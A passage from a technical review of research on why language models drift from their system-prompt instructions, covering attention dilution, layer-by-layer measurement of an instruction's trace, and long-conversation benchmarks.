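The shares of the offset follow from the exponents. At half strength, the bias on the prompt lowered α to 0.48, so it preserved more of the trace than the full placebo did. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by only 2.6%, a quarter of the increase under the full placebo.

But the placebo also lowered α in layer 6, from 0.56 to 0.34. This was about half the effect of the real bias, which lowered it to 0.11. Xiang's explanation is that the first tokens of the continuation, which come straight after the prompt, already carry its trace, so more attention to them also relays some of that trace.

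Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The evidence is strongest for the untrained model, where attention is almost even and the bias cut α from 0.35 to 0.06. In a trained model, extra attention to the prompt would slow the fading even if something other than dilution had reduced that attention, such as a learned tendency to attend to recent text. The experiment shows that low attention to the prompt is part of the reason its trace fades, but it cannot separate dilution from the effects of training. A version with a separate correction for each head stopped the decay entirely in the trained model, but it more than doubled perplexity, so that network was no longer working normally.

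### Attention during a conversation

Li and colleagues' attention curve is nearly flat within replies and falls between them. It comes from one head of LLaMA2-7B, the 11th in layer 24, while their main evidence of instruction drift comes from a different model, LLaMA2-chat-70B. They say the curve shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

They also point out that the pattern of plateaus and drops contradicts the idea that attention is spread evenly across tokens. It is consistent with Xiang's bound, because a head can stay below that limit while weighting tokens by their content. A head that gives little weight to the model's own recent words but a lot to each new user message would produce this pattern.

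A more recent measurement looks much more like dilution. *Style Amnesia* (2025) measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, a spoken-conversation model, after an instruction to speak slowly. The instruction received on average 8.55% of the attention in the first reply, then 1.70%, 0.90% and 0.59% in the next three. If the share falls as P/(P + t), its reciprocal should rise in a straight line as the text grows. The reciprocals here are about 12, 59, 111 and 169, with increases of 47, 52 and 58, which is almost the pattern dilution would produce if the turns were of similar length. The figures are averages for whole replies, so they cannot show whether attention was flat within each one.

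Over distances of 5 to 100 tokens, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which attention in four models falls exponentially with distance and then levels off. No single curve describes all heads and models.

### Why attention weights can mislead

A large attention weight adds little to a head's output if the token's value vector is very short. Attention sinks are the extreme case. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink tokens' value vectors tend to point opposite to those of meaningful tokens, so attending to a sink can cancel part of what a head collects from the rest of the text.

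A system prompt is at the start of the context, where attention sinks usually form. A plot of attention to the prompt may therefore partly show a sink, which would be there whatever instructions the prompt contained. This could contribute to the plateaus in Li and colleagues' curve.

Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the decay of the offset only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, attention weights did not capture the information that arrived by relay. Later, attention sinks and punctuation within the prompt received most of the weight but carried no information specific to the prompt.

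Attention also failed as a warning sign in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026). The paper computes three signals for every generated token: the last layer's attention to the prompt, the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A weighted sum of the three gives a "Fatigue Index" between 0 and 1.

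Marwah and colleagues tested how well each signal identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. They scored the signals by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random output from that quarter above a random one from the rest. Guessing scores 0.5. The index scored 0.98, entropy alone 0.95 and distance alone 0.93. Low attention to the prompt scored 0.31, worse than guessing, because the most repetitive outputs tended to have more attention on the prompt than the others. The index still gives attention the largest weight, 40%, because Marwah and colleagues regard it as the signal closest to instruction following.

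They did not test that link. Their outputs ended at 120 tokens, and the failure they predicted was repetition, which itself lowers entropy. They state that the index does not cover departures from instructions unless they appear as repetition. The distance signal is also a flawed measure of the prompt's trace because it compares hidden states at different tokens in a single run, so it can grow because the words have changed, even if the prompt's influence has not changed. Xiang's offset avoids this by comparing the same token in two runs.

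### The trace in the output probabilities

A trace in the hidden states matters only if it changes what the model writes. Marklová and colleagues measured this final effect in their study of poems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in probability between the writing and rating prompts at token x followed

difference = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

for tokens 10 to 100. The difference halves over this range, from 0.041 to 0.020. A power law with the same two endpoints would have an exponent of about 0.3, about half of what Xiang found in hidden states. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since they describe different models and quantities. The texts also differ in a way that could matter: one of the two prompts had asked for the poem, whereas Xiang's passages were unrelated to either prompt.

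A hundred tokens are too few to show whether the decay is exponential. The fit is uncertain enough that the fading part could halve every 38 tokens or every 98. The results are also mixed on whether the effect fades to zero. In seven of the 12 pairings of a writing prompt with a rating prompt, the estimated floor, the level where the fading stops, was clearly above zero. Xiang's theorem doesn't rule out such floors, because it applies to much longer texts.

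Three of the five models in this study had instruction tuning, later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The effect of changing the task persisted in two of them, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the third, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the effect followed much the same pattern as in the two models without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model retain its prompt's influence, but three models are too few to tell.

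Averages can also hide a strong effect at a few tokens. When models write out their reasoning before answering, reasoning that opens with "Okay" or "Alright" usually runs longer than reasoning that opens with "To" or "First". In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took existing reasoning on school mathematics problems, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 unchanged and let the model continue. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing the opening to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average. Changing an opening typical of short reasoning to "Okay" lengthened it from 48 tokens to 510. The effect was much weaker on programming tasks, where new openings shortened the remaining reasoning by 5 to 13%.

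The text in between was identical, so it could not have carried this influence. When Liu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities under two openings, the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When they blocked attention to the first token at only these positions, the gap in length between outputs that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%.

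An instruction's influence may be just as uneven as an opening word's. A ban on bullet points presumably matters most where a list could begin and hardly at all in the middle of a word. An influence that appeared at only a few places would barely show up in an average over 16 tokens and eight passages, such as Xiang's.

### Limits of the offset measurements

Xiang measured offsets only in models without instruction tuning, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang expects that the system prompt's trace may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B attended more to the system prompt after chat training, which suggests slower fading, but attention is an unreliable measure of the trace.

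The shared continuation also removes the prompt's indirect influence through the text the model has written. Isolating the trace requires this, but it means α cannot predict how well the model will follow its instructions.

Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences, and nothing in the passages required the model to use them again, though a real conversation may. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o had to reproduce instructions from earlier in a conversation. 61% of its answers were exact, and it averaged 0.82 on a measure of overlapping word sequences where 1 is an exact match. Since the model could still retrieve the instructions, the paper attributes the drop in performance on its other tasks mainly to a failure to track and follow them. So a faint trace in the hidden states, measured on text that doesn't depend on the prompt, doesn't mean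 that the model can no longer retrieve the prompt.

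## Measuring the instruction's trace from layer to layer

Xiang's prompt offset faded at different rates in different layers, but those rates measure fading from early tokens to late ones. An instruction's signal could also weaken between the first layer and the last, even in a very short text, and the rates don't measure that.

### Three ways of finding out

One way to measure an instruction's trace is to subtract a model's vectors under one instruction from its vectors under another, as Xiang did for the prompt offset, and compare the difference across layers. Its length indicates how strong the signal is, and its direction shows whether different layers represent the instruction the same way. But a difference inside the model may not affect the output.

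Activation patching directly tests whether a vector affects the model's answer. Researchers copy the vector from one run into another, at a chosen layer and token, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the answer changes, the vector carried something the answer depends on, but if the answer stays the same, the information may have been at a different token.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, gave three Llama models short records such as "glyph: sigma, fruit: orange" and asked for one of the fields. They then replaced the vectors at the requested field's name with those from a run that requested the other field. This usually changed the answer up to a certain layer and almost never did after it. Replacing the vectors at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect until that layer and changed answers after it, although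 less often than replacing those at the field's name had done earlier. The information had moved from one token to another, so a measurement at the instruction's own tokens would have suggested that the instruction had faded, when the model had already read it.

Patching one layer at a time can also understate an instruction's influence. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) copied vectors from the last token of an instruction into a prompt without it. Patching two layers together improved the rank of the correct answer by more than the combined improvement from patching each one separately.

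The third method is to find the attention heads that attend to the instruction's tokens, then disable them or transplant them into another model. This can miss part of the mechanism if it involves many heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that models use more heads to infer a task from an instruction than from examples.

### A robot-control model in which the signal weakens

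The clearest measurement of an instruction's trace weakening from layer to layer comes from robot control. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which generate a short video of what should happen next together with the robot's movements. These models often repeat the task they learned for a scene, whatever the instruction. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new instructions in familiar scenes, the OpenWAM model achieved the instructed goal in 5.1% of attempts and the goal from its training in 80.9%.

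OpenWAM has 30 layers, which Ji and colleagues call blocks and number from 0. In each block, image tokens attend to the instruction in a separate step. That step doesn't divide attention between the instruction and the image tokens, so dilution cannot explain the failures.

To isolate the instruction's signal, Ji and colleagues used scenes with two candidate objects. The original instruction names object B, which the model prefers from training, and the new one names object A. The image is the same in both runs. At each block, they average the vectors of the image tokens that cover each object, giving x_A and x_B, and subtract one from the other under each instruction:

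d_A = x_A − x_B, when the instruction names A

d_B = x_A − x_B, when the instruction names B

They then split these differences into two components:

I = (d_A − d_B) / 2

U = (d_A + d_B) / 2

Therefore, d_A = U + I and d_B = U − I. Changing the instruction reverses the sign of I and leaves U unchanged. Suppose, using invented single numbers instead of vectors, that d_A is −20 and d_B is −28. Then U is −24 and I is 4. If positive values make the robot reach for A and negative values make it reach for B, it will reach for B under both instructions, even though the instruction changes the value. U combines the model's learned preference with ordinary visual differences between the objects, and this method cannot separate the two.

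In the original OpenWAM, the length of I was below 0.8 in blocks 0 to 4. It rose in blocks 5 and 6, peaked at about 7 in block 11 and fell to between 1.4 and 2.6 in blocks 18 to 27. These are lengths of vectors averaged over many scenes, so signals that point in different directions partly cancel out. The direction of I also agreed less between two sets of scenes in the late blocks, so some of the decline may reflect a direction that varies more between scenes rather than a weaker signal in each one.

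The weak signal could still control the robot if it was made strong enough. Without retraining the model, Ji and colleagues added 32 times each scene's I to the instructed object's tokens at block 8. The model then completed 70 of 132 new goals, up from 5, and still completed all 132 original goals. This was a drastic edit, because the added vectors averaged roughly 180 to 220 in length, compared with about 70 for U. The result shows that I points in a direction that affects behaviour, but not that a mild boost would be enough.

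### Training the signal to be stronger

Ji and colleagues' training method, linear-decodability supervision (LDS), strengthens the signal without such edits. During training, simple linear classifiers read the image tokens at blocks 9, 19 and 29 and predict which parts of the image show the instructed object. The model's training loss becomes

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.25 × classification loss

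The new instructions come with labels for the object's location but no demonstrations of the movements. After 1,024 training updates, Ji and colleagues discard the classifiers.

A short calculation explains why this should strengthen I. Suppose a classifier scores the difference between the two objects with a weight vector w. To identify the right object under both instructions, it needs

w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0

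Together these require w·I > |w·U|. Since U is the same under both instructions, making I larger is a direct way to satisfy the condition.

LDS training had this effect at block 8, where the length of I rose from 3.4 to 14.1 and that of U fell from 26.1 to 22.9 in scenes that Ji and colleagues had left out of training. I also remained large in the late layers, exceeding U in every block from 16 onward. Training changed the direction of I little in blocks 5 to 11 but much more from block 14, so it seems to have amplified an existing signal in the earlier blocks and partly changed that signal in the later ones.

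Behaviour on LIBERO-CF improved in all three models that Ji and colleagues trained:

| Model | Instructed goal, before LDS | Instructed goal, after LDS | Original tasks, before LDS | Original tasks, after LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

In scenes without LDS labels, OpenWAM still reached the instructed goal 49.6% of the time and InternW0-Δ 67.7%. On a real robot, the training movements only involved pressing a red button. OpenWAM failed all ten trials that called for a green or blue button before LDS and succeeded in all ten afterwards.

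A transplant experiment suggests that most of the improvement from LDS training comes from changes up to block 8, rather than from the stronger signal in the late layers. Ji and colleagues took the vectors for the first video frame from the LDS-trained model at block 8, put them into the original model, and let the original weights compute the rest. They scored how far the robot's first 32 movement commands brought it towards the instructed object. The transplant recovered 98% of the improvement in scenes used for LDS training and 88% in the others. When they steered the original model only at block 8, it completed 67 of 132 goals, and steering at blocks 14, 20 and 26 as well raised that to 68. In training methods that add an instruction signal at every layer, the signal added at late layers may therefore come too late to change the outcome.

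An experiment on another robot model, Motus, shows that attention may reveal little about influence. Ji and colleagues used pairs of instructions that differed by one word, and swapped the information that single layers had taken from the text. Nearly all of the effect on the robot's movements came from layers 1 to 10. Attention to the instruction peaked at layers 24 to 28, where swapping had a negligible effect. These results come from only six of the 87 sets of instructions they tried, the ones that reliably changed Motus's behaviour.

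Motus generates movements by removing noise from a random starting point in 20 steps, and most of the instruction's effect came in the first step. Swapping in the text information from another instruction at that step scored 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the movements switched fully to those for the other instruction. Swapping it in the other 19 steps scored 0.13. The partly formed plan carried the first step's effect through the later ones, much as a page of French keeps a language model writing in French.

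### Prohibitions that take effect in the last layers

When a language model is told not to use a word, the late layers matter far more. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and forbade that answer. Violations rose with the word's probability without the ban, from 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8.

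Rana tracked the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vector at an intermediate layer. The word had almost no probability before layer 22. In prompts where it was the strongly expected answer, its final-layer probability without the ban was 0.93 or 0.94, whether or not the model obeyed once the ban was added. With the ban, the probability fell to 0.22 where the model obeyed but only to 0.86 where it didn't. Most of this difference came from the small network in the last layer, which pushed the output towards the word more strongly when the model disobeyed.

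Rana then replaced the vector at the position where the answer begins with the vector from a run without the ban. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Information about the ban was still present at other tokens in those layers, where later layers could read it.

From about layer 20, patching had opposite effects in prompts where the model had obeyed the ban and prompts where it had violated it. Where the model had obeyed, removing the ban's effect raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure is the ban's whole effect by construction, because replacing the final vector replaces the entire prediction. At layers 24 and 25, patching raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers could still apply most of the suppression by reading the ban from earlier tokens.

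In the failures, the same patch lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, so the vectors computed with the ban favoured the word more than those computed without it. This can happen because a ban has to name the word it forbids. "Do not say Paris" puts "Paris" into the context and activates the model's representation of it, which can make the word more likely if the suppression is too weak. Psychologists describe a similar effect in people who try not to think of a white bear.

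However, most failures were not caused by priming. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the violation, and in the rest it made little difference. Rana's patching sample probably overstates priming, because it drew about equally on prompts with low and high original probabilities, while most violations involve words that were already very likely. Attention again did not predict failure. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

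In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) place the conflict earlier in the network. They disabled attention heads one at a time and found that early layers mostly suppressed a forbidden word, some heads in layers 12 to 17 strongly promoted it, and heads beyond layer 20 had smaller effects. These results may be compatible with Rana's, because Rana studied a single model and found that the small networks contributed more to the difference than attention did. A test of attention heads would not measure the small networks' contribution directly.

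Late layers can also override a signal that earlier ones have computed correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model preferred the correct answer only 50.5% of the time, but the word "not" shifted its prediction in the right direction in 97.4% of cases. Middle layers built a representation of the negated idea, and attention in later layers then promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later layers from reading most of the text, accuracy rose to 67.8%. They used the same test sentences to choose the best layer at which to start blocking, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

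### Models in which the signal grows

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie about whether statements were true. At each layer, they found the direction that separated true statements from false ones under each instruction. The two directions were nearly the same in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9 and pointed almost opposite ways in the late layers, so the instruction changed the late layers most. Yang and colleagues excluded answers that disobeyed the instruction, so these results cover only cases where the model followed it.

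They examined the disobedient answers separately. When the model was told to lie but told the truth, its vectors still matched those of successful lies along the direction that separates the two instructions, but they matched those of honest answers along a direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. So an instruction can remain detectable in a model's late layers without determining what the model writes.

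One study suggests that training can reverse the decline of an instruction's effect in a model's deeper layers. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) put requests such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before English sentences and measured how much the attention within each sentence changed. The change was smaller in the deeper layers of LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, but larger in those of Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. A prefix of random words did not produce this growth. The sentences averaged only about ten words, however, and a change in attention need not change the output.

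In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of what training changes. They took ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and copied weights or activations, one component at a time, from the tuned version into the ordinary one. They then checked whether the internal signal of an instruction, such as one to write in capital letters, reappeared.

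Their results suggest that units in the small networks of early layers help create the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and units in later layers turn it into words. The most important heads attended much more to the instruction than the same heads did in the untuned model. Disabling a few of them badly damaged performance on the capital-letters task, but restoring only those heads in the untuned model recovered little. These heads can therefore pass on the instruction's information but cannot create it. The method worked for only six types of instruction, because the signals for the others were too weak to analyse.

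Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied OLMo-2 models and reached a compatible conclusion. A model without instruction tuning already forms a compact representation of the instruction at its last token, but that representation only determines which later computations the model performs once the model has been tuned.

### Whether a weaker late signal means less influence

An instruction's signal does not weaken with depth in every transformer. It declined in the original OpenWAM and in LLaMA's attention, but in instruction-tuned Llama models the differences grew with depth, and LDS kept the signal strong in OpenWAM's late layers without changing the architecture. The result also depends on where researchers measure, since the signal can disappear from the instruction's tokens and reappear at the end of the prompt.

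The length of the signal is a poor guide to its influence for two reasons. First, a late layer may come after the model has effectively settled the outcome, as in OpenWAM, or at the point where it does so, as in Rana's experiments with Qwen. Second, the instruction's signal has to outweigh any opposing signal. Ji and colleagues estimated the direction at block 8 that OpenWAM uses to choose between objects. In scenes without LDS labels, U contributed −9.5 along this direction and I contributed 2.8. The total of −6.7 favoured the familiar object. After LDS, U contributed −5.5 and I contributed 12.8, and the total of 7.3 favoured the instructed object. A signal that stayed the same from layer to layer could therefore still lose influence if the opposing signal grew.

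A loss between layers cannot explain instruction drift by itself, because it would already be present in the first reply. If a model follows a ban on bullet points at turn 5 and breaks it at turn 16, something must have changed as the text grew. Less information about the ban may reach the middle layers, or the added text may strengthen competing signals in the later layers. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, because nearly all used short prompts.

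## Behavioural experiments on long conversations and long answers

As a conversation grows, the system prompt gets further from the next reply, but other things change too. The user adds text, the model's own mistakes stay in the context as examples, and new instructions may arrive. An experiment that compares early replies with late ones measures the combined effect of all these changes. Researchers can attribute a fall in adherence to length only if they hold the other changes constant, which few experiments do.

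### Two chatbots and a probe question

In 2024, Li and colleagues published an early benchmark for instruction drift. They wrote 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, characters to play, fixed answer formats, facts to remember and languages to speak. Each prompt comes with a probe question and a short Python function that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the score is a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is French.

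Two copies of the same model, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. Li and colleagues then return to each round, replace the last message the tested copy received with the probe question, and let it answer again. The probe and its answer don't become part of the conversation, so the researchers can use the same question to measure adherence at every round without affecting later ones.

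In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each given a randomly chosen system prompt, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own prompt. Li and colleagues also asked it the partner's probe question and scored the answer against the partner's instruction. That score rose as the conversation went on. The tested copy never saw its partner's system prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages. Growing distance from the system prompt could explain why a model stops following its own instruction, such as speaking French, but not why it starts following its partner's, such as sounding joyful.

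Drift also occurred when the partner had an empty system prompt, so drift does not require a competing instruction. But a partner without instructions still writes ordinary English, which works against an instruction to speak French.

LLaMA2 is an old model with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, but the decline is not limited to its generation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which adherence fell with conversation length across several model architectures.

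### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage ran 4,416 debugging sessions with 12 models from eight providers, and requested the incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Three of the eight rules require the model to write something and five forbid something. These are the percentages of Mistral Large 3's reports that followed each rule, with 30 reports at each turn:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
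|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

In an abstract published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gamage presents the drop in compliance with the bullet ban by turn 16 as the result for prohibitions in general, and reports 100% compliance for requirements. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell considerably, but the other three prohibitions mostly held.

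Gamage reports results for individual rules for only four models, and the models don't all fit the same pattern. Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet ban in 60% of reports at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It always included the incident number but added the audit tag, also a requirement, in fewer than half of its reports at every turn tested. Nemotron 120B got better at following the requirements. It included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already broke at least one in every report at turn 5, so this measure could not show any later decline.

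Gamage suggests that the difference comes from the same kind of copying that keeps a model writing in French, because following a requirement leaves text to copy and obeying a prohibition does not. Nemotron's improvement fits this explanation, since each correct reply would make the next one more likely. The audit tag in Qwen's reports does not fit, since it is also visible text that the model could copy.

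The ICML abstract presents this explanation as established, but the full paper says the experiment cannot separate copying from a loss of attention to the rules. If a model uses prohibited bullets at turn 10, they are still in its context at turn 16, so a few early violations could lead to many more. Gamage suggests testing this by giving the model a corrected history with no violations, but did not run that test.

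The sessions had three versions, or arms, to test whether extra text does harm by itself. The first had only the three tools needed for debugging, and produced the figures above. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third added 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, with the same structure but no connection to cloud operations. These were meant to match the cloud descriptions in length, but were about 29% longer.

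Gamage ran the third arm on only two models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cloud tools raised the share of reports with a violation by 12.7 percentage points on average, and the monitoring tools raised it by about 5 points, or 38% as much. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cloud tools raised it by 7.3 points and the monitoring tools had no effect.

This doesn't fit well with Gamage's conclusion that dilution causes the violations. If all tokens competed equally for attention, the longer monitoring descriptions should have caused more violations than the cloud ones. Cloud tools may attract more attention in a debugging session because they look relevant, which would make dilution depend on content as well as length. Gamage also found that violations rose with the number of tokens, not the number of turns, but this doesn't show that dilution was the cause, because the sessions with cloud tools had many more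 tokens.

### Contrary examples at short range

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (May 2026), Camassa and Shiller gave 13 models an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 replies that the model had not written, all answering "EU", and asked a new question. They used 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and number of planted replies.

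Some instructions required a fixed phrase, as in this example. Others required a full response, such as a translation into Russian when the planted replies were in French. The table shows adherence averaged over all numbers of planted replies, and the smallest tested number at which adherence was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Fixed phrase: 50% or lower at | Full response: average | Full response: 50% or lower at |
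|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Four of the 13 models, including the last three in this table, dropped to 50% or lower on fixed phrases after a single contrary reply. The instruction was then only a few dozen tokens away, so distance cannot have caused the drop.

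Lengthening the planted replies also helps separate the effect of distance from the effect of examples, because it moves the instruction further away without adding examples. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 10% of the time when the replies were "EU" and 17% when they were a one-word classification of the question. When they were one to three sentences on a set topic, it followed the instruction 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller improvement. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied text is harder to copy than the same word repeated. This does not hold for every model, since Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99% with "EU" to 51% and 73% with the sentences.

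The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write a fixed phrase 87% of the time when the phrase was true or agreed with its trained values, such as "I love being helpful". In equally long conversations with the instruction and the planted phrase swapped, so that it had to write "I hate being helpful" or that the earth is flat, it complied 6% of the time.

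A model in this experiment may also reasonably infer that the user might have changed their mind, because the user keeps asking questions without objecting to the wrong answers. Hermes-4 70B reasoned this way in one conversation, concluding that the instruction to translate into Russian was probably a mistake. In another, its reasoning settled on "USA" but it then wrote "EU". It restated the instruction correctly in both conversations, so it still had access to the instruction.

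Camassa and Shiller tested this possibility by adding to the instruction a warning that they would write some of the replies themselves. For the "USA" instruction, the warning raised Gemma-3 12B's adherence from 14% to 54% and Gemma-3 27B's from 8% to 35%. Five of six models improved, even though the instruction was no closer to the final question. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. They attribute this to noise in a small sample, but the drop is large for noise alone.

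The experiment shows that contrary examples are enough to override an instruction. It doesn't show that distance is harmless, because it included no comparison with 50 neutral or obedient replies. Contrary examples also can't explain how drift begins in a conversation where nobody plants them. The first mistake must have another cause, such as chance, the user's text or the instruction's weaker influence.

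### One instruction over fifty turns

Canaverde and colleagues took 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models with simulated users who each set 50 tasks. When a single constraint applied from the first turn to the last, average accuracy fell by 26%. The accuracy of the best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12%. Another language model judged the replies, and a check found that it wrongly failed about 12% of the answers that followed the constraint. These errors lower all the scores but would not obviously cause a decline over the conversation.

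In another version, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a new instruction in a long context. This is evidence against the simplest form of dilution. If attention were spread evenly across the context, a new instruction at turn 41 would get the same tiny share as an equally long one from turn 1, and accuracy would not recover.

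The recovery also suggests that contrary examples do much less harm when they come before an instruction than when they come after it, as in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. Models seldom satisfy these constraints unless asked, so most of the 40 replies before turn 41 probably broke the new constraint, but the models still followed it. Earlier contrary examples may still have some effect, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn.

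Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed version in which users added or replaced constraints at random. Every active constraint was at most 15 turns old, so none should have dropped out of a model's context window. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, although the number of constraints varied in this version too.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) held the number of turns constant and changed what the user said. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In one condition the user only said "Continue", and in another the user kept pressing for more novelty or another component. Claude Opus 4.6 scored adherence on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 3.77 for proposals written in one turn and 3.45 after six turns of pressure.

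The average was slightly lower, at 3.66, after six neutral "Continue" turns, but the turns may have had no effect. GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals in that condition, and in the conditions that both GPT-5.4 and Opus judged, it scored Sonnet about 0.81 lower than Opus did. Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the proposals, so the change of judge could lower the average by about 0.12, more than the whole difference.

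Kruthof also had the models restate the constraints during these conversations, and their restatements were about 97% accurate. Under pressure, GPT-5.4 still departed from at least one constraint in 8% of its proposals and Llama-3.3-70B in 93%, according to Opus. Most of these departures stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 8% of those written in one turn. Llama-3.3-70B was the model least affected by repeated examples in Camassa and Shiller's experiment with fixed phrases, so a model that keeps to its instructions despite such examples may still depart from them in response to a user's requests.

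### Long documents

Testing a model on a single long answer excludes the effect of later user messages. In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked models to write documents with many similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week or a skyscraper design with a description of every floor. Each prompt had five instructions for single parts, one for a range of parts and one that recurred at intervals. For example, the 34th floor might need an aerial gym, floors 1 to 9 a shopping mall, and every tenth floor from the 20th a small garden. The documents were meant to be about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long.

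An instruction for floor 34 is a good test of direct influence, because nothing on the first 33 floors has to mention a gym.

The benchmark has three scores. The first is the share of the requested parts that the model wrote. The second is the share of specific instructions it followed among the relevant parts it wrote, and the third is the share it followed among all relevant parts, written or not. If a prompt gives specific instructions for ten floors, and the model describes six of them and gets three right, the second score is 50% and the third is 30%.

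| Model | Parts written, 16K → 32K | Followed, of parts written | Followed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83.0% → 60.5% | 34.4% → 36.3% | 27.2% → 20.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |

The last column falls in the longer documents mainly because the models left out more of the document. This drop could be mistaken for fading, but the middle column rises for every model that Wu, Hee and colleagues tested at both lengths. The middle column isn't a clean measure of adherence either, because some models wrote only the parts that the prompt singled out.

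Adherence was low even at the shorter length. GPT-4o-mini did best, following 33.4% of all instructions. The benchmark has no much shorter document for comparison, so its results can't show whether the models could follow these instructions at the start and stopped doing so later. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### Long reasoning before the answer

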